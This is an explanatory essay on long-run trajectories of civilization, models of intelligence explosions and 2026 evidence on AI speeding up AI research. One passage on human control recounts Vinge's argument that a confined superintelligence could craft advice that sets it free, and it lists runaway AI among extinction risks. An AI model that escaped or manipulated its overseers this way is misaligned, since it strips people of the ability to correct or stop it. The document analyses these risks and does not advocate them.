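# Long-run trajectories of intelligence growth and humanity's place in them

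## What a long-run trajectory is and what is claimed about humans

The long-run trajectory of civilization is the path it takes over the whole period in which it could exist. Most forecasts of population, income or climate stop within a century or so. People who study long-run trajectories consider thousands, millions or billions of years, and several of them expect machine intelligence to play a large part. A narrower question is where humans would stand in such a future. Proposed answers range from comfortable rule over obedient machines to extinction. One proposal is that people will end up as *subordinate computations*, meaning human minds that a larger system runs as processes for its own purposes.

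*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) treats a trajectory as a time series that tracks some attribute of civilization, such as population, economic output or quality of life, from now until civilization ends. Choosing the attribute is difficult, partly because over a million years "economic output" may stop meaning anything we would recognise. The choice also depends on ethics. Someone who cares about total welfare will want to plot a different attribute from someone who cares about average welfare, the worst off, or only suffering. The paper therefore leaves the vertical axis of its charts unlabelled.

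Their definition of human civilization covers any civilization that traces back to the present human population, including one led by robots or other beings that humans engineered. They chose this broad definition because species change over long periods, and they did not want to keep asking whether the civilization was still human. But under this definition, a galaxy full of machines with no living people could count as a thriving human civilization, so we cannot infer from a rising trajectory what place humans have in it, if any.

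### Four classes of trajectory

Baum and colleagues sort possible futures into four classes. In a *status quo* trajectory, civilization changes without a sharp break and stays broadly recognisable to someone alive now. They cite United Nations population projections for 2100, with a 95% range of roughly 9.5 to 13.5 billion people, all of which could be status quo futures. In a *catastrophe* trajectory, something does civilization serious harm. The simple case is extinction. If some people survive, the trajectory depends on what they can rebuild. Baum and colleagues are more hopeful about farming than about industry, which arose only once, in Britain, and which survivors would have to restart without easily reached coal and oil.

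A *technological transformation* trajectory begins with a breakthrough that changes the course of civilization. The examples are manufacturing that assembles materials atom by atom, biotechnology that alters human nature, and AI that surpasses people. This class includes futures in which human minds are uploaded into computers or something superior replaces humanity. It also includes some of the worst futures, in which whoever or whatever controls the technology makes most lives worse than being unconscious. In an *astronomical* trajectory, civilization settles space with colonies that can survive without Earth. The classes overlap, since a new technology could cause a catastrophe or carry people to other stars.

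The authors put no numbers on the four classes, but they argue that the status quo is unlikely to last. The Sun is growing warmer and larger, and it will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years. Major extinction events have been frequent enough in Earth's history that a civilization like ours would probably not survive that long anyway. Surviving such dangers may require transformative technology or settlement off Earth, and a civilization that has either has already left the status quo. The authors also cite the fast pace of change in technology and society, and the fact that farming and industrialization each changed the course of history before.

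These considerations differ a good deal in strength. The physics of the Sun is hard to dispute, but it is compatible with a hundred million years of more or less the same. Only the argument from pace and precedent bears on the next few centuries, and it depends on what counts as the status quo. Baum and colleagues concede that this is a matter of interpretation, since ordinary trends, compounded for long enough, also lead to an unrecognisable world. They also concede that they may be underestimating how durable the present order is, though they think people living in it are at least as likely to overestimate it.

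If the present course will not hold, can anyone now alive affect what replaces it? The authors work through this under one ethical view, time-neutral total utilitarianism, which counts all welfare equally whenever it occurs. They chose the view as an illustration, and some of the fourteen reject it. It yields five candidate priorities:

- reducing the risk of human extinction
- reducing the risk of lesser catastrophes from which advanced civilization never recovers
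- hastening technological breakthroughs, and making sure that they improve welfare
- hastening space settlement, with the same proviso
- improving lives in the near term, on the ground that nobody can change the long run or knows how to

Baum and colleagues reject the last of these because they judge that people have real opportunities to steer. They do not infer this from the instability of the status quo, since a civilization doomed whatever it does is also leaving the status quo. They also think that a large catastrophe short of extinction may matter as much as extinction, because survivors might never rebuild industry and even a recovery would take time. Earlier writers had often treated extinction as categorically worse than any disaster with survivors.

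How much a civilization loses from a delay depends on what stops its growth. Suppose it doubles in every unit of time, so its size is $2^t$, and a setback of $n$ units reduces this to $2^{t-n}$. If growth stops at a fixed size, say because every habitable planet in the galaxy is full, the delayed civilization reaches the same size $n$ units later and loses only that time. If growth stops at a fixed date, for instance when the expansion of the universe has carried the remaining galaxies out of reach, the delayed civilization stays smaller by a factor of $2^n$ permanently, which is about a thousand for a delay of ten doublings.

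The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank that Baum directs, stated the conclusion more strongly in its public summary, writing that whether humanity meets catastrophe or something better "depends on what people do today". The paper says only that some current actions *may* be able to affect the outcome. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a reason, specific to AI, for thinking that the present matters unusually much. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, so that hard-to-reverse decisions would come in rapid succession. One challenge they list is the *lock-in* of values, where lock-in means that some feature of civilization is fixed for a very long time.

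### Intelligence, and computation as a stand-in for it

Treating machine intelligence as a driving force requires some way to measure it. In most of this literature, *intelligence* means the ability to find actions that achieve goals across many kinds of problem, and nobody has a satisfactory unit for it. *Computation* is the step-by-step transformation of information according to rules, whether by a chip or a nervous system. It can be measured in operations per second, bits of memory and joules per operation. Engineers have decades of records of its price, and physics limits how much of it a given quantity of matter and energy can perform. Writers on the subject therefore often use computation as a stand-in for intelligence.

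The roboticist Hans Moravec made the substitution openly. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he estimated that imitating one gram of rat brain would take 50,000 MIPS (million instructions per second), and that imitating a 1,500-gram human brain would take almost 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. (Scaling by weight alone would give 75 million MIPS.) Personal computers of 1999 fell short of this by a factor of a million, and he thought two or three more decades of progress at the same pace would close the gap. He called this a "risky extrapolation". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) described a 1992 workshop where some participants placed the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of a human brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally assume. If they were right,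 Vinge reckoned, the hardware might fall short by a factor of about ten billion.

Even a correct estimate of the brain's computing power would leave out the program. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's mind running at very high speed would add up to one human insight. He called a human-level mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity" and thought "strong superhumanity" would be profoundly different. Partly to account for differences in programs, researchers now often count *effective compute*, the amount of hardware computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result with half the operations doubles effective compute on the same machine. Moravec thought people could overstate the importance of programs. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he wrote that the view that hardware is already sufficient and only concepts are missing can seem plausible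 for reasoning but is preposterous for sensing, since eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) makes the more radical objection that intelligence is not a single dimension, so the phrase "smarter than humans" has no meaning. This is an argument against using any single number, including computation. It is a weaker argument against the idea that machines could overtake people on each of many dimensions separately, and the classic argument for runaway machine intelligence depends only on that idea. A count of operations can never show whether a system has experiences or what it is trying to do, and both bear heavily on where humans would stand.

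### From Good to Kurzweil

The worry is about as old as electronic computing. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) collected early statements of it, including Alan Turing's 1951 remark that at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control". The statistician I. J. Good then described the mechanism that later writers repeat. In an early version, Good (1962) started from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He wrote that spending many times as much would probably produce a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, and spending a little more would produce "the baby Newton". People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

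Good's fuller statement, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In present usage, *recursive self-improvement* is AI doing some or all of the research that produces better AI, and an *intelligence explosion* is a period in which this makes AI capability grow at an increasing rate. Good showed how the loop could start, but not that each improvement would come more easily than the last, and whether the loop speeds up or gradually stops depends on that.

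He also attached a condition that people who quote him sometimes omit. In the passage as Vinge quotes it, people could stop inventing after the first ultraintelligent machine only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Vinge took up the argument in 1993, but wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded". He saw several routes to it besides AI, including computer networks that wake up, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, though he noted a friend's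 observation that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. If the Singularity did not happen, he wrote, hardware progress would level off because people could not automate the design of ever more complex machines, and the world would have very powerful computers that never woke up.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea popular with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In its first chapter, he predicts that technology's growth rates will stay finite but become so extreme that unenhanced people will experience a rupture in history. According to the publisher's description of his sequel, AI will pass human levels by the end of the 2020s and brains will connect directly to it by 2045. In Kurzweil's account, technology becomes "indistinguishable from ourselves". If he is right, the question of whether humans or AI will be subordinate mostly disappears, except for people who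 decline to merge.

### Three things "subordinate computation" can mean

Vinge also gave an early version of the claim about subordination. He suggested that after the Singularity there would still be niches for automation of roughly human ability, including "self-aware daemons in the lower functioning of larger sentients". (In computing, a daemon is a program that runs in the background.) These creatures need not be biological or have started out as people, though they might be the closest thing left to what we now call human. The claim that humans themselves become subordinate computations can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

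It can mean that people become hosted software. An *emulation* is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think as that person does. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) pictured such minds trading their labour for memory and processor time in an economy full of better-adapted programs. This requires that a mind can run on different hardware and that some technique can capture enough of the brain's detail. The emulation must also earn its running costs or have a patron to pay them. Even then, it is subordinate only if somebody else controls the terms on which it runs, so an uploaded person who owns the computer and whom nobody else can switch off is not subordinate.

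On another reading, people become working parts of a larger individual, as cells are parts of a body, which does not require uploading. *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of Blaise Agüera y Arcas's book *What Is Intelligence?*, places AI among the rare events in which formerly independent living things combine into a larger unit, with people and machines as the partners. He describes this as symbiosis, which leaves open whether the human partner is subordinate. The strong form of the claim requires that people lose the ability to live and reproduce outside the whole, and that natural selection comes to act on such wholes. It also requires that the whole uses people for thinking, because otherwise "computation" is only a figure of speech.

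The last reading is that people exist as simulations inside a larger mind, somewhat like characters in a novelist's head, but detailed enough to be conscious. Moravec's essay also includes this idea, describing vast minds that replay human history. The reading could be true only if a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person has experiences of its own, and if some minds have spare computing power and a reason to use it to simulate us. It doesn't require any living person to move into a machine. The simulated people could be based on people long dead, or on nobody who ever existed, in which case "humans become simulations" loosely means that most human-type minds are simulated.

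A human mind run as a hosted emulation or used as a working part has to be useful enough to justify running it when purpose-built software is available for the same job, unless somebody supports it for other reasons. Replayed ancestors don't face this condition.

### Control, ownership, sidelining and extinction

Continued human control is a less exotic possible outcome, but it also depends on certain conditions. Humans would choose the machines' goals and keep the power to correct or stop them. Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, thought that confinement or built-in rules would let people use superhuman systems safely. Vinge doubted both because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would have ample time to devise advice that incidentally set it free, and rules strict enough to be safe would produce a weaker system than a less cautious rival's. So control requires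 machines that do as they are told and a world in which nobody gains an advantage by loosening the rules. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that even if a superintelligence wanted to obey, people would struggle to give it sensible instructions.

Humans might instead be owners who do not work. Machines would do nearly every job, and people would live on returns from capital or on what governments tax and hand out. This arrangement could survive the loss of wages only if property remained and the law still protected the claims of people who contribute no labour and could not defend those claims by force. Enough people would also need to hold such claims.

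Or machines might sideline humans, who would stay alive, perhaps in comfort, but without much say. An essay published by Edge, *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, describes a mundane route to this, in which company boards, which already delegate power, hand more of it to computers as computers get better at running companies. A forum post, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, describes the end state as a humanity whose future could be as good as possible "within the constraints of resources allocated to it". This outcome requires that the handovers be irreversible and that the machines have some reason to leave people a share of the resources. Sidelined people might not notice their loss of power. In the kindest future Vinge could imagine, those who stayed unaltered might have "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

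Extinction requires machines that can kill every human and that do so, either deliberately or as a side effect. Baum and colleagues were persuaded by an earlier study of chained disasters, which found that humanity is hard to wipe out without a single decisive catastrophe. They thought catastrophes from transformative technologies were more likely than others to be decisive, and they counted runaway AI among the extinction risks.

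One of these positions can turn into another. Owners could lose influence over a century and die out over a thousand years, while some of their neighbours upload themselves and others refuse. A claim about where humans end up therefore needs to include a date and the group of humans it applies to.

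## How AI research done by AI could speed up AI progress

How soon any of these outcomes could arrive depends largely on how fast machine capability grows. Nearly every forecast of very fast growth relies on Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, and part of that loop already exists. In the simplest models, whether the loop speeds up or gradually stops depends on one exponent.

### The growth equation

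Let $A$ measure AI capability, and suppose the speed at which it rises depends only on its current level:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{r}$$

The constant $k$ sets the pace and $r$ sets the strength of the feedback. At $r = 0$, better AI is no help in research and capability rises in a straight line. For $r$ between 0 and 1 it does help, but the percentage growth rate still falls over time. At exactly $r = 1$ the percentage rate stays constant, which is exponential growth. Above 1 the percentage rate keeps rising (superexponential growth), and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date:

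$$t^{*} = \frac{1}{(r-1)\,k\,A_0^{\,r-1}}$$

where $A_0$ is the starting level. This is a finite-time singularity.

A made-up example shows how much small differences in $r$ matter. Suppose capability starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year.

| $r$ | After 5 years | After 9 years | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | never |
| 0.5 | 12 | 30 | never |
| 1 | 148 | about 8,100 | never |
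| 1.1 | 1,024 | 10 billion | year 10 |
| 2 | – | – | year 1 |

After one year, though, $r = 1$ gives 2.7 and $r = 1.1$ gives 2.9. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that models like this are extremely sensitive near the border between kinds of growth, while measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. People who use these models think the curve may fit for a while, perhaps across many orders of magnitude of capability, before other factors take over.

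### Where the exponent comes from

Much of the recent work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises the level of technology:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

$L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is the productivity of each. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, reflects the effort lost when people working at the same time chase the same ideas and spend time coordinating. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, doubling the staff raises output by only about 41%. The exponent $\beta$, which is positive, reflects how ideas tend to get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.5, each doubling of $A$ cuts the growth rate that a fixed staff can sustain by about 29%.

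The usual example of the second effect is Moore's law, the long run of regular doublings in computing power. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that sustaining these doublings now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. In Jones's equation, the number of human researchers has to keep growing just to sustain exponential growth.

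AI changes this because software can supply the workforce. Suppose AI does all the research, and let $A$ now be the efficiency of the AI, so that doubling $A$ lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. With a fixed amount of computation $C$ devoted to research, the labour supply is $L = CA$. Substituting gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

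This is the earlier growth equation with $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. Growth is faster than exponential when $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, meaning that when efficiency doubles, the extra labour speeds up progress more than the increased difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

Here $r$ always means the exponent, and the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is called the "return to research". Other authors use $r$ for the ratio. The exponent and the ratio cross 1 at the same point but usually differ elsewhere. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.3$, for example, the exponent is 1.3 and the ratio is 2.

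The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is easier to measure. When efficiency and research effort have both been growing steadily, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put both at a tripling each year, which makes the ratio exactly 1, on the border. The published estimates they collect vary widely. Some researchers find that algorithms for the main stage of training improve by 2.5 times a year at the largest scales and only 1.5 times at small ones, while one estimate for the whole process of building a model is 10 times a year. If effort triples each year, efficiency gains of 2.5 to 10 times a year imply a ratio between 0.8 and 2.1. Growth in effort is also uncertain, because estimates of staff growth at the leading companies range from a doubling to a tripling each year.

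Ord points out that this derivation describes an explosion of labour more than of intelligence, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. He therefore regards it as something of a lower bound. His point seems right, but the equation also has no separate term for experiments, so it will overstate growth if research needs more experimental computation as well as more thinking.

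### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the power-law equation, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a product of the form of the equation. Replace $kA^r$ with a general function $f(A)$. The time it takes to climb from $A_0$ to infinity is then

$$t^{*} = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

and there is a singularity only if this integral is finite. (The function also has to stay positive, or growth stops.) For superexponential growth it is enough that $f(A)$ eventually outgrows every multiple of $A$, which is a weaker requirement.

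If $dA/dt = A \log A$, then $A$ eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date. Its proportional growth rate is $\log A$, which itself grows exponentially, so $A$ grows as an exponential of an exponential. Ord suggests this could happen if $A$ is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number, because they benefit slightly from one another's work. Kurzweil preferred the same formula in 2003 because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

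The gap is narrow, since $A^{1.001}$ is enough for a singularity. Ord says he would have treated it as a footnote if he had stopped there. But accounting for the time a feedback loop takes to go round makes the gap much wider.

A laboratory trains a model, which helps to design the next one, which the laboratory then trains. Ord calls the length of each round the *generation time*. If every round takes a month, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite by then, however large the improvements are. For example, if each round adds $A^2$ to a capability level of $A$, growth is double-exponential, whereas under the continuous equation with the same feedback, $dA/dt = A^2$, capability becomes infinite in finite time.

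Reaching infinity by a definite date therefore requires the rounds themselves to get shorter. Let $T_n$ be the duration of the $n$th round and $\Delta A_n$ the capability it adds. Ord's singularity theorem says that capability becomes infinite in finite time if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n \text{ grows without limit}$$

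The condition on time is named after Zeno because it allows infinitely many steps to fit into a finite period. The proof is that a finite capability cannot become infinite in finitely many steps, and that with infinitely many steps it passes every level unless its gains add up to a finite limit.

Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If the rounds shorten as $1/n$ and each one multiplies capability by $2^A$, capability grows extremely fast, but there is no singularity because the rounds' total duration, the sum of $1/n$, is infinite. If the rounds instead shorten slightly faster, as $1/n^{1.01}$, capability reaches infinity in finite time even if each round adds only $1/n$ to it. A shrinking *doubling time* is therefore no evidence of a coming singularity, since doubling times can fall towards zero while the generation time never changes.

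Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and developing better training methods takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software scaffolding around itself in seconds, but it would soon exhaust the improvements available from scaffolding alone. His theorem is hard to fault, but it may matter little in practice, because the absence of an asymptote would not much comfort someone living through double-exponential growth. Ord similarly notes that if AI merely made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade's worth of progress every year.

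### Doublings that take half as long each time

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff built the classic example in 1985. As Ord retells it, AI takes over the work of keeping Moore's law going, so each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the researchers who produce the next one. If the first doubling takes 24 months, the second takes 12, the third 6, and so on. The total is

$$24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + \dots = 48 \text{ months}$$

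and at month 48 the speed is infinite. Moravec later showed that the doublings do not have to shorten this fast for a singularity to occur.

If every doubling must take at least a month (an illustrative figure) because somebody has to build and test something, the first five doublings still go as before and finish at 46.5 months, with computers 32 times faster than at the start. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later one, so growth becomes exponential at about 4,000-fold a year. There is no longer a singularity, but twelve months after the fifth doubling the computers are about 130,000 times faster than at the start.

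Ideas getting harder to find would delay the singularity in Solomonoff's example but would not by itself prevent it. If the 18-fold rise in researchers since the 1970s covered about twenty doublings, each doubling took roughly 15% more work than the last. With that adjustment, each doubling in the example takes 58% as long as the one before, instead of 50%, and the singularity moves from month 48 to about month 57. The example leaves out much more serious obstacles. Faster chips have needed growing amounts of capital as well as labour, and factories take time to build no matter how fast an AI thinks. Physics also limits how far the process can go.

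### The choice of measure

There is no agreement on what $A$ should measure when the subject is intelligence, so some claims about acceleration are less meaningful than they look. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale. But Elo is logarithmic in the odds of beating a given opponent, and measured by those odds, the same programs have improved exponentially. A claim that AI capability is growing "superexponentially" may likewise be true on one reasonable scale and false on another.

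Whether there is a singularity depends less on the choice of measure. If a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm, so switching between these two scales makes no difference. But one measure can go to infinity while another stays finite. Ord's example is the average time a system runs before making a mistake. That could become infinite at a definite date, but it would only mean that the system had become 100% reliable at that kind of task.

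He thinks the best-known measure of AI progress has this problem. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the sort of computer work METR tests, but could still be bad at learning from few examples. Effective compute has a related weakness, since unlimited computation would not obviously help in areas where nobody can automatically check an answer's quality.

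Cunningham and colleagues build this possibility into their model by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back for algorithmic progress to accelerate. The accomplishments that Genewein and colleagues list from recent AI research fit this distinction fairly well, since most are in areas where results are easy to check: computer-verifiable mathematical proofs, a 500,000-line program translated into another language in under two weeks, and nearly a thousand security flaws found in the Linux kernel. The essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* goes further, arguing that a system can only become good at solving problems if it has a source of those problems, and that the only source is slow interaction with the real world. If that is right, an intelligence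 explosion confined to a data centre would produce a system that is brilliant at AI research but not much else. Cunningham and colleagues leave open the possibility that a narrow system might overcome this limit by discovering how to make models learn efficiently in new environments.

### Ceilings, and the shape of an explosion

Even a good growth model stops holding at some point, and Ord lists several limits that could cause this. Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. Intelligence might stop well below that level, at the most that the solar system's matter and energy can support. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use computation inefficiently. Missing training data could leave a system weak in whole areas, or the first AI to start an intelligence explosion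 could have a defect that stalls it early. Several of these stopping points are much lower than the limits of intelligence itself, which discussions of an intelligence explosion often assume are the only place it would end. Different explosions might also stop at different points.

Putting a minimum generation time together with a ceiling, Ord describes a sequence that he finds quite plausible:

- Humans do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
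- AI takes over more of the work, and generation times fall. The growth rate climbs, so growth is superexponential.
- Generation times reach their minimum. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
- Capability nears its ceiling and levels off.

The sequence depends on each round improving capability by a fixed proportion, and nobody knows whether that would happen. Still, it shows that growth could accelerate for a time without leading to a singularity. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by 10 percentage points each month, capability after $t$ months would be roughly proportional to $e^{0.05t^2}$, which is finite at every date.

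Ord also concludes that monitoring the process has limits, because whether growth ends in a singularity depends on how the feedback behaves at every level of capability, including levels that no machine has reached. Strong returns measured today are some evidence of an explosion, but they can't confirm or exclude one.

### Frictions, and whether more researchers overcome them

Genewein and colleagues extrapolate from the trends of the last decade. Each year, better hardware has multiplied the computation a dollar buys by about 1.5, spending on hardware has grown 2.5-fold, and algorithms have become about 3 times as efficient. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion. Even if spending stopped growing, they estimate that the cost of a fixed piece of AI work would fall by three quarters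 each year. A job costing \$1 billion now would then cost about \$250,000 in six years and just under \$1,000 in ten. They acknowledge that the true growth rate could be considerably higher or lower.

The report describes four routes from roughly human-level AI to AI that outperforms large organizations. Developers could keep scaling up models, data and computation, or find a fundamentally different kind of AI. Many AI agents might combine into a collective that is smarter than any member. AI could also improve itself recursively, for example by writing better code, generating training data for its successors, and dividing labour in ways that free up resources. The routes can run in parallel, and progress on one may help another.

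The paper also lists seven possible bottlenecks that could slow this progress. Developers could run out of good training data or be unable to pay for ever larger systems. Training large neural networks might prove insufficient, and research may get harder. AI trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. Governments or the public may deliberately slow things down. The seventh bottleneck is evaluation, which seems especially serious for self-improvement because a system that modifies itself needs a way to tell whether the change made it better. Nobody has a test of general ability above the human level that is both reliable and fast. The paper treats the importance of each bottleneck as an open question.

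The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) is more sceptical in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that the idea of self-improving machines soon becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on growth assumptions that lack adequate support, and that the best-known philosophical defences, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, do not overcome the case for scepticism. Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper sets out the argument Thorstad attacks, which is essentially Good's. In the notation above, that argument establishes that $\lambda$ is positive, but its conclusion requires $\lambda$ to be greater than $\beta$.

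Genewein and colleagues agree, citing Thorstad, that sustained growth towards a singularity is a strong assumption. But they respond to the claim that the process will stop as ideas get harder to find. Training 18 times as many human researchers took decades. If AI researchers are as good as human ones, a company could run about 20 times as many within hours by diverting computers from other work, or in a bit more than a year by waiting for effective compute to grow that much. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to believe that hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers would make a negligible difference.

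Part of this reply is circular. Effective compute grows tenfold a year only if algorithms keep improving, and whether research will keep improving them is the point in dispute. Without those improvements, hardware and spending increase compute by a factor of 3.75 a year, and an 18-fold increase takes a little over two years. That is still much faster than training people, so the reply still supports a large burst of progress. It gives much less support to the claim that the burst would sustain itself. Multiplying the workforce by eighteen raises the growth rate once, and the rate then falls as ideas get harder to find, unless the workforce keeps growing fast enough. Thorstad disputes the claim of growth by orders of magnitude, and a burst that faded would be compatible with his scepticism.

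AI progress may depend more on computation for experiments than on the number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research computation on experiments and only about 10% on final training runs. If researchers cannot substitute thought for experiments, adding more of them will achieve little. The paper also cites the only attempt to measure how well they can do this, which was inconclusive. Smarter researchers might need fewer experiments, but nobody has measured that either.

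There is also evidence that many past improvements in algorithms helped only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the amount of training computation limits the benefit of better algorithms, so capability stops rising when computation does, however good the algorithms become. They also suggest that the evidence may not reflect a real limit. Researchers may have found methods suited to large scales because they expected computers to keep growing, and would have found others if they hadn't. Revenue from better AI could loosen the constraint by buying more chips, but that loop is slower than one that runs entirely in software.

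### Measurements of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made a first attempt to estimate how strong the loop is now, asking whether progress would keep accelerating with no further growth in human staff or computation. In their model, it would if the product of three quantities exceeded 1: the return to research, the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI, and the extra capability that comes from more efficient algorithms. They assume the return to research is 1 and measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch's data suggest that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so the loop would sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by more than about 15%.

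The real figure appears to be lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI had no clearly established benefit for software engineers. Claude Opus 4.8, a later Anthropic model, scores 16 points higher, and the company's staff more recently reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds to 9% per point, and according to the paper, the staff very likely overestimated their gain.

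However, the comparison is sensitive to the assumed growth in algorithmic efficiency. The table varies only that assumption, using estimates that the paper itself cites.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times a year | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times a year | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times a year | 2.1 | 7% |

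On the highest estimate, the threshold drops below 9% and the conclusion reverses. It could also reverse if the benefit of AI has grown recently. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points, it would amount to 19% a point. Other adjustments strengthen the original conclusion. A survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% a point. Research effort should also rise by less than individual productivity, because labour is only one of its inputs. A research note from METR (2026), where two of the paper's authors work, calls the calibration "very loose", and the two say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

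Staff surveys are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and found that the company's survey of its employees provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

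Anthropic has since published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that share is 26%, up from under 1% in February 2026. More than 90% of the work involves AI at least as a collaborator, and in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate work that AI produced.

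If AI did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest went at its old pace, research would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps with much of the rest. When one part of a process speeds up, the time the other parts take limits the overall gain, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, now that Claude writes so much of the code. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's figure that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research progress. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is more relevant. Its Mythos Preview model made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time in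 April 2026, against 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the daily AI spending of the company's median researcher rising from close to nothing in February to around \$600 by late August. In July the company said that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Spending on this scale suggests that the researchers find AI useful. But spending and computation are inputs to research, and if research effort is rising faster than algorithms improve, the return to research is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

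Direct tests of what AI adds on its own have so far been less impressive. METR based a test on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that METR estimated people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. METR then gave six AI models up to \$10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimized version, and they made only small contributions.

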